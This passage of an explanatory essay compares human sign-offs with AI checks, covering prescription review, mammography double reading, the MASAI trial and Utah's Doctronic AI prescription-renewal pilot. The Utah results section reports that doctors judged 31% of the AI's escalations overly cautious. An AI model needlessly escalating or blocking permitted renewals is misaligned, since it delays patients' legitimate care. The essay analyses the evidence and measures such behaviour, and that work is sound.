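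The FDA discourages using overall agreement on its own and recommends reporting separately how often the new test agrees with the old one's positive results and with its negative results. The last column of the table shows how often each system agreed with the doctors' stops. This reveals the flaw in the program that approves everything, but the faultless system still scores only 29%, because the doctors' other stops were mistakes.

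As the FDA puts it, "agreement is not a measure of 'correctness.'" When a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect one, the new test may be much better or much worse, and the FDA says no statistical method can determine which. Agreement data are still useful for finding the cases the panel should examine.

### What keeping both would add

The service could also keep the doctors and add the AI, stopping any request that either of them would stop. The number of unsafe requests this catches depends on how far their catches overlap:

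- If their misses are independent, 32% of unsafe requests get past both (80% × 40%), so together they catch 136.
- If the AI already catches everything the doctors catch, together they catch 120, and the doctors add nothing.

In theory the total could reach 160 if the doctors caught only requests that the AI missed. That might happen if the AI specialised in blood results and the doctors in facts that patients had told them.

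If the doctors and the AI decide independently, keeping the doctors adds 16 catches to the AI's 120 and about 95 needless stops to its 294. That is about six needless stops per extra catch, compared with 2.5 for replacing the doctors with the AI. The doctors would also have to keep reviewing all 10,000 requests, which would take 167 hours at a minute each, or more than ten hours for every unsafe request that only they caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious those 16 requests are. It would be if several of them could be fatal.

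These calculations assume that the doctors check as they did before. If they can see that the AI has approved a request, they may look less closely at it.

### Which humans to use as the baseline

Researchers often compare AI systems with people, but they rarely report the details needed to judge the comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing AI models on images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for participants and one gave their screen resolution.

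*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, would fill many of these gaps. Under it, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's, or explain why they have no human baseline.

Which people an AI should be compared with depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes sense for comparing an AI with people in general, but such a sample would be a poor substitute for the doctors who approve prescriptions.

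*TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement in designing experiments, sets a much higher bar. It recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two attempt each task. The expert baseline for a task is the best human attempt. This is a sensible way to test whether an AI can match strong experts, but it doesn't represent ordinary practice. In the prescription example, suppose five doctors review each request independently and the test counts only the best answer. Each doctor catches 20% of the unsafe requests, but together the five catch 67%. The AI, which catches 60%, would appear worse than the doctors, although it catches three times as many unsafe requests as any one of them.

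The human baseline may already include AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give people access to AI and measure the effect on their work. It notes that many thresholds for dangerous or expert-level AI don't specify whether the humans in the comparison have AI assistance. If half of a clinic's doctors already consult a chatbot about difficult renewals, a test that took the chatbot away would compare the new AI with a check the clinic no longer uses.

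### Two radiologists as a check

Many European countries have two specialists read each screening mammogram. If they suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. In the prescription example's terms, a detected cancer is a catch and a false alarm is a needless stop. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Few other sign-offs can be checked against an outside judgement this good.

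Researchers had measured the second reader's contribution well before the Swedish trial reported its results. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women in England. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or 8.9%. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,280 women. These cancers were smaller and likely to be less aggressive, so the second reader's contribution to saving lives may be less than 8.9%.

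The first reader alone would have recalled 38,295 women. Recalling every woman flagged by at least one reader would have raised the number to 49,857, but the English centres settled disagreements by arbitration, which reduced it to 32,863. Double reading with arbitration therefore recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and it also found more cancers.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch region where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. A woman was recalled if either radiologist wanted it, without arbitration. Among 99,013 mammograms, the first reader found 616 cancers. The second found 82 more and caused 530 more false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

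The Dutch figures also show how much the two readers' misses overlapped. There were 866 cancers, including those that surfaced during about two years of follow-up. The first reader found 71% of them and missed 250. If the second reader's misses had been unrelated to the first's, the second reader would have found 71% of those 250, or about 178, but actually found 82. Some of the cancers both readers missed were probably invisible when the mammogram was taken, so shared blind spots explain only part of the shortfall.

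Not all second readings are independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women in England. About a third of the second readings were blinded, meaning the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of blinded readings and 33.0% of unblinded ones. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding made almost no difference. Seeing the first decision therefore seemed to make second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not more likely to miss something after an all clear. Cancer detection was similar with and without blinding. The blinded and unblinded readings came mostly from different centres, which may explain some of these results.

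Researchers had compared software with a second reader before. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 study of 28,204 women in which one reader using an older kind of detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The reader using software recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

### The MASAI trial

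Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which added the *interval cancers*. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

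| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The catch rate is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers. It was significantly higher with AI support (p = 0.031), with 44% fewer readings. False alarms barely changed, whereas in the prescription example the AI's extra catches came with needless stops.

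The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

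AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced between screenings as interval cancers. That number would have fallen by far more if all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. Most of them would probably have come to light at the next screening or later, and some perhaps never. The catch rate rises both when screening finds a cancer two years early, which can save a life, and when it finds one that would never have caused trouble. The second is called *overdiagnosis* and leads to needless treatment.

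The severity figures are somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and these were mainly small. About half of the increase in non-invasive cancers was in high-grade ones, which are more likely to become dangerous. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI support (38 against 48) and fewer of the generally more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues present these differences only descriptively. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

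MASAI meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Random assignment made the two groups of women similar, and the baseline catch rate of 73.8% came from control-group radiologists doing their normal work in the national programme.

However, a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so the results support replacing many of the second readings but provide little evidence about replacing the first.

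### Other ways to use the AI

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several arrangements on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review and meta-analysis, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The result for AI alone is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for removing radiologists altogether than a trial in which AI had actually worked without them.

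ScreenTrustCAD also tested keeping both radiologists and adding the AI as a third reader. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Like arbitration in England, the discussion lets people dismiss the AI's false alarms before anyone recalls the patient.

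In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools this result with those of the two Swedish trials but advises readers not to use the pooled figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. An AI that improves on one radiologist may not improve on two, so a hospital should look for a trial whose control group resembles its current practice.

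In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the researchers also follow up interval cancers, a trial of that size could show much more precisely than MASAI whether AI support reduces them.

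## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI made by Doctronic assesses patients' requests to renew prescriptions. In the first results, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. That agreement rate doesn't show whether the AI is safer than the check it would replace, because nobody measured how many unsafe renewals those doctors would have caught, or how many Utah's doctors catch in ordinary practice.

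### How the AI handles a request

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Doctronic's terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, both parties signed in October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months and covered only state rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

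The agreement listed 192 drugs that the AI could renew, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Ramipril, the drug in the example of the patient with high potassium, is among them. The AI can't renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
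2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent version of the prescription.
3. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she should have had.
4. The AI recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can send it back to a doctor.

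The AI would probably miss the high potassium unless the patient knew about it and mentioned it, because Surescripts shows which drugs she collected but not her blood results. Her doctor's system has the result, though the doctor may not look at it.

### Three phases and one name

Under the agreement, doctors check less as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
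| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some accounts of the later phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, describes Phase 2 as a check on a 10% sample, which would be much less checking than the agreement requires.

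The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to Phase 2. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change.

Doctors in Phase 2 can still find every kind of error, but often only after the patient has taken the first tablets. In Phase 3 they will never see most errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals and 100 of them are unsafe. A 5% sample would contain about five of the unsafe renewals, and a reviewer who catches half of them would notice two or three. That may be enough to reveal a problem with the system, but it protects very few of the 100 patients.

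Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the listed prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI will decide independently. The agreement protects doctors from state discipline when their only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In those phases, nobody needs to have looked at the case before the drug goes out, so the signature establishes only who is accountable. The state's FAQ describes such a refill as "signed and approved" through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. Approving a protocol involves checking its rules, without checking whether a particular patient has high potassium.

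### The dispute over the baseline

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" so that doctors can adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this reassessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

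The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care, because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision in Phase 1. They invited the board to look at the pilot's data, particularly how often doctors agreed with the AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a drug. It points out that other prescribers often lack the full record too. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. In ordinary primary care, according to the memo, covering clinicians often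 approve refills in queues "with limited individualized review" of recent blood tests, vital signs or changes in the patient's health.

The board described the review that the written rules call for, while the office described what clinicians do in practice. Practice is the right comparison, but the office had little evidence for its description. It concedes in its memo that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals "are limited". The only source it cites in that passage is an article about gaps between medical record systems, which is weak support for a claim about how carefully doctors read.

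The state's two replies are also hard to reconcile. In April officials relied on a doctor's review to make the pilot safe, and in May the office argued that doctors' reviews of refills are often cursory. Both could be true if doctors hired to check an AI are more careful than those clearing a colleague's queue, but only measurement could show whether they are.

### The office's own caveats

The office acknowledges in its memo that its comparison with emergency doctors and pharmacists has limits. An emergency doctor without the full record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her history, but a text conversation with an AI offers neither. The office also accepts that past records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the kind of care the pilot covers, because the safety of a dose can depend on how the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed.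 It therefore concludes that the comparison is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model.

It nevertheless decided against requiring medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who declined why. It argued in part that the records would add only modest safety, because the drug list already excluded injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

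Several drugs on the list call for blood tests, which weakens that argument. The memo describes kidney tests as relevant to the diabetes drug metformin. It also proposes that Doctronic have current lab results on file before releasing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a recent blood panel for the diuretic chlorthalidone. For these drugs at least, the office seems to agree that a conversation and a dispensing record are not enough.

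The office had better reasons to worry about access. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If the state required records, some of these patients might go without their tablets, which can be more dangerous than taking them without a review. The memo also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their drugs as prescribed. The estimate covers every reason for missing a drug, including cost and forgetting, so it doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

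The right baseline therefore depends on the patient. For someone with a regular doctor, the alternative to Doctronic is that doctor's refill queue. For someone without a regular doctor, it may be a telehealth visit, a 30-day emergency supply or no drug at all. An AI could be better than the alternative for the second patient and worse for the first. To find out, the state would need to know who uses the service and what they would have done without it. According to the memo, nobody knows how the patients who choose the service differ from others.

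### What ordinary refill approval involves

Some evidence suggests that doctors approve refills quickly. By one estimate, a doctor spends about 30 minutes a day on 10 to 25 requests, or 1.2 to 3 minutes on each. Doctronic's proposal lists eight things for its AI to assess, including side effects, interactions and allergies. A doctor who assessed the same eight in that time would have 9 to 23 seconds for each.

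As with the Utah judges and the Mayo pharmacists, a short average time doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. The doctor may already know the patient, and a nurse may have looked up the blood tests beforehand. But 1.2 minutes is too short to contact the patient, so a doctor working at that pace relies on what is already in the record. Doctronic similarly wrote in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient.

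When prescribers at the Boston clinics described earlier overrode a kidney warning on a renewal, reviewers judged only 36% of the overrides appropriate. This suggests that doctors miss or dismiss real problems in long-standing prescriptions. But the study covered one kind of fault, and only cases in which software had already issued a warning, so the figure doesn't measure how often doctors catch problems when they approve refills.

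The office is probably right that ordinary refill approval falls well short of the reassessment the board described, but this evidence doesn't show how far short. An AI that catches 50% of unsafe renewals would be a large improvement if Utah's doctors catch 20%, but a danger if they catch 70%.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one doctor found the decision appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

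For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows, if the figure for overcaution applies to all escalations:

| | Doctor thought a renewal was fine | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 655 (698 after the second doctor) | 65 (22 after the second doctor) |
| **AI escalated** | 87 | 193 |

We can calculate the AI's catch rate if we treat the doctors' judgements as correct. If we count only the 22 cases that neither doctor approved as misses, the AI caught 193 of 215 problem requests, or 90%. If we count all 65 cases that the first doctor queried, it caught 193 of 258, or 75%. Either way, it needlessly escalated about 11% to 12% of the sound requests.

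These figures would be respectable if the doctors were a sound reference standard, but there are reasons to doubt that. The doctors worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to succeed. They were checking decisions the AI had already made, which could have influenced their judgment. Nobody gave them unsafe renewals to see how many they would stop, and a doctor who approved nine renewals in ten without reading them would produce about the same 91%.

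The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient on ramipril never mentioned her potassium, the reviewer would see nothing wrong and approve the renewal, and the results would count this as agreement. Even a perfectly careful reviewer could miss the problem, so the 97% agreement is not evidence that the AI catches problems that only the medical record would reveal.

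The second review could only raise the figure, because a second doctor examined the renewals the first had queried but not those the first had approved. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, 99% would pass if one approval were enough, and 83% if both were required. A fairer test would also have sent a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This would happen if the AI were as good as a doctor, but also if everyone approved nearly everything. Two doctors who each approve 98% of requests at random will agree 96% of the time.

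### Safety reports and the limits of 250 cases

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the AI, the company had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

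The lack of incidents is mildly reassuring, but a doctor had approved every renewal, so it reflects the AI and the doctors together. Like the Houston hospital's count of pharmacists' errors, the incident count also leaves out anything that went unnoticed or unreported. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when a user deliberately tries to trick the system. Their findings can help prevent abuse, but they don't show how often the AI misses a problem when a patient is honest.

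The sample is also small. Even if careful review found nothing wrong with 250 filled prescriptions, the true rate of unsafe renewals could be as high as 1.2%. Catch rates are even harder to estimate. If 2% of requests are faulty, 250 requests contain about five faulty ones, and catching three of those would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The new rule requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, which gives the state more data overall, but the sample for each group is still too small to estimate these rates precisely.

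Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it too cautious. If tuning makes the AI escalate less often without making it better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, it will miss more of the unsafe ones. On the more favourable figures above, signal detection theory predicts that halving the needless escalations would cut the catch rate from 90% to about 81%. The AI would then let through about 40 problem requests in every 1,000 instead of 22. The office has welcomed the overcaution for now and told the public that it isn't rushing to reduce it.

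In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Results from Phase 1 apply to the version that doctors reviewed then and may not hold for a later one.

### The American College of Physicians' letter

On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It wrote that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not establish safety by itself, and that an evaluation should also test whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or works less well for underserved patients.

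This list of tests is better than the one in the agreement. The Phase 1 measures in the agreement are how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with the AI, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A system that approved unsafe renewals could do well on all three if the doctors reviewing them missed the same faults.

In its letter, the college asks for rigorous evidence about the AI but not about the doctors who would otherwise approve the refills. It treats the queried renewals as a reason to keep physicians involved, and they do show that the AI and the doctors sometimes disagree. But a second doctor usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information, so many of these cases may be differences of opinion between doctors rather than errors by the AI.

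### How Utah could have measured its baseline

The state could have measured ordinary refill approval before the pilot began. It would have needed a few clinics willing to share past requests for the drugs on Doctronic's list, including requests that doctors refused or changed. Independent doctors and pharmacists would then have re-reviewed a random sample blind, using the full record as it stood at the time.

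In the earlier example, a re-review of 500 approved requests gave a range of 13% to 37% for the doctors' catch rate. With 2,000 approved requests and the same share of faults, the range would narrow to about 18% to 30%. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours of expert time, which is reasonable for a question on which the state intends to base its rules. The panel would also examine all the stopped requests to count how many were sound.

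The clinics could also add requests from fictional patients to their live queues. This would be especially useful for testing whether reviewers catch rare but dangerous faults, such as a blood thinner renewal for a patient who has begun to bleed.

Overdue monitoring is easier to measure, because the record shows whether a patient has missed a test. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado used it to compare refills managed by pharmacists with the usual approval process. Utah's clinics could use it to compare ordinary renewals with Doctronic's. But it would detect only missed tests, so it would not have flagged the patient on ramipril, whose tests were up to date but included a dangerous result.

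Doctronic's AI could then have interviewed patients with new requests at the same clinics and made its own decisions, without affecting their prescriptions, while doctors decided the requests as usual. The panel would have judged both decisions against the full record. This would have shown how much not seeing the record worsens the AI's decisions, how much not opening it worsens the doctors' decisions, and how many patients the AI and the doctors each delay needlessly.

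### Where the pilot stood by December 2026

The state has responded to some of the criticism. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from Doctronic's list, leaving 190 drugs. Its slides for the medical board also mention stronger requirements on medical records, clearer terms on liability and an independent evaluation of the pilot's data. The main question is how many problems both the AI and the company's doctors missed. To answer it, the evaluators would need to re-review cases with the full medical record, not only confirm that the company correctly counted how often its doctors agreed with the AI.

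Seven months after the partnership began, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and according to the state's FAQ, the office decides on any extension. The FAQ doesn't make clear whether the office granted one or whether any group of drugs has reached Phase 2, so there is no good basis for saying that Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions on its own.

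*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that in October the state added three pilots to its wider programme that could eventually run without human review. August AI will handle refills, as Doctronic and another company, Legion Health, already do under their own agreements. Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's AI will go beyond refills and issue first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Health systems like these have the refill queues and full records that a baseline study would need.

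The state still judges these systems mainly by how often they agree with doctors. According to its FAQ, an AI that starts new treatments must reach at least 95% agreement, and miss none of its automatic exclusions, before it can apply to move to retrospective review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla already claims agreement above 96%. In the first stage, two independent doctors must also approve every prescription, according to the FAQ. If neither sees the other's decisions, the state could use the overlap between the faults they find to make its first estimate of how many faults its reviewers miss.

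## If the human check is weak, should it be repaired, replaced or kept?

A low catch rate shows that a check needs attention, but it doesn't show whether to repair, replace or keep it. The case for replacement is strongest for routine hospital orders, where software can apply most of the rules. Repair can also work, since doctors seem to act on a warning more often when a pharmacist passes it on than when it pops up on their screen. The arguments for keeping a weak check are plausible, but hardly anyone has tested them. An organisation that brings in an AI can't assume that a person watching it will catch what it misses.

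### The cost of reviewing nearly everything

In 2009 the pharmacist Allen Flynn argued that hospitals waste pharmacists' time by making them acknowledge almost every medication order. As Ojha and colleagues summarise it, many orders are low-risk and highly standardised, so approving them takes little thought but creates a lot of clerical work. If software handled those orders, pharmacists could do more for patients elsewhere. Dennis Tribble argued the same year that automating order review is delegation, not abdication.

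A pharmacist who delegates a task to a technician still decides what to hand over, checks samples of the work and takes the task back if the work is poor. A pharmacy can delegate to software in the same way, but switching it on and never examining what it approves would be abdication rather than delegation.

The time at stake may be modest. In the study that timed orders by complexity, Ojha and colleagues report that hospitals could save 4.1 to 7.6 seconds per order if pharmacists stopped verifying the simplest drugs. The Houston medical centre described earlier handled about 1.9 million orders in a year. Even if every order yielded that saving, the centre would free only about 2,150 to 4,000 hours, or one to two full-time posts in a department of 50 pharmacists. Flynn could reply that a pharmacist who no longer has to keep returning to a queue gains more than those seconds, because long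 uninterrupted periods are worth more than scattered short ones.

His argument also depends on what pharmacists would do instead. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) rated the evidence for having a pharmacist review all orders before the first dose as "limited", and the evidence for having a pharmacist on ward rounds as "medium strength". These ratings give Flynn some support, though "limited" may mean only that few people have studied universal review.

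Estimates of the value of other pharmacy work depend heavily on their assumptions. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, a pharmacist reviewed the medicines of 128 patients and made 113 interventions. The work cost €2,559, and the researchers calculated that it avoided €42,330 in costs, at €1,084 per adverse drug event, which implies about 39 prevented events. If only 2.6% of the interventions had prevented an adverse drug event, the share Cabri and colleagues assumed for serious prescribing errors, the review would have prevented about three events and avoided about €3,200, only about €600 more than it cost.

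The rules for American hospitals have changed little since Flynn wrote, according to Ojha and colleagues, and the profession rarely discusses automating order review. Some hospitals elsewhere have automated part of this review. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes software that sorts children's prescriptions into seven levels. Pharmacists review only Level 6, the complex orders that need someone to weigh risks against benefits. The software releases or blocks the rest, and a doctor who wants to override it needs a pharmacist's approval. Pharmacists now review about 4% of prescriptions by hand, or more than 7,000 a month.

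The software has replaced routine manual review for the other 96% of prescriptions, although its developers call it decision support and not a replacement. The workload fell, as Flynn wanted. Whether this is safe depends on how many released prescriptions are faulty, which the hospital could estimate by re-reviewing a random sample.

A hospital can also keep the pharmacist and use software to choose which cases to review. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a project by Jourdan and colleagues in which a program picked out high-risk and restricted drugs for review. The team estimated that this would have prevented 213 days of hospital care in six months, including 73 in intensive care, and saved €5.09 for every euro spent. Like the Irish figure, this estimate depends on assumptions about harm that never happened.

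### Grading warnings by severity

Before replacing doctors' responses to drug alerts, a hospital could try to improve the alerts. A common idea is to grade them by severity, so that the most dangerous combinations look different from the trivial ones.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, while the other did not. The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from a single year:

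| Alerts | Accepted with grading | Accepted without grading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the most severe alerts at the graded hospital were *hard stops*, which block the order and left doctors little choice. A hard stop changes the outcome without adding scrutiny, and it is dangerous when the alert is wrong. In some instances, hard stops have kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because doctors could override those at both hospitals. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study didn't compare results before and after grading at either one.

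A hospital can also drop the less serious alerts. Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

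To see which alerts doctors had responded to, the researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the doctors may not have changed their behavior. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and the hospital had about 4,461 of those in the first period too. The other 223 acceptances would then have come from roughly 14,800 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would raise the average to 3.9% even if every doctor behaved as before. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they could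 have compared severe alerts alone. The hospital also lost whatever protection those 223 changed orders had provided.

After doctors were shown fewer interaction alerts, their acceptance of duplicate alerts didn't change and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell. If alert fatigue had been the main problem, the reduction should have made them more attentive to both. Perhaps the cut was too small, since one order in six still set off an alert.

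Grading alerts by severity works only if the grades are reliable. At the large teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Almost half of those alerts concerned a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* calls for a universal framework for rating the severity of interactions. Without one, the same interaction may get the top grade in one hospital's software and the middle grade in another's.

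### Sending the warning to a pharmacist

Changing who receives a warning looks more promising than changing its colour. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. For 22 of them, they could measure from changes in patients' charts how often prescribers took the advice. Pop-ups that interrupted the prescriber had an average acceptance rate of 38.7%, compared with 61.6% for the alternatives (p = 0.026 for the difference).

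Only seven of the 22 studies tested alternatives. In four, the software alerted a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor. The other three used faxed or mailed alerts, or a check that the doctor started. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only feature that seemed to raise acceptance, but Hussain and colleagues judged this from a plot, without a separate statistical test. The pharmacists also handled particular subjects, such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where doctors may be more willing to take advice.

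Neither grading nor requiring doctors to give a reason for an override showed such an advantage in the review, which excluded hard stops. This isn't surprising, because doctors can give a reason without checking anything, just as they can sign without checking. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who overrode an alert and promised to monitor the patient left evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases.

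Two trials tested warnings about benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. In *Improving the use of benzodiazepines*, alerts sent straight to family doctors made no difference to prescribing. In the other trial, a pharmacist contacted the doctor whenever an alert appeared, and prescribing improved. The trials used different alerts, so the pharmacist isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

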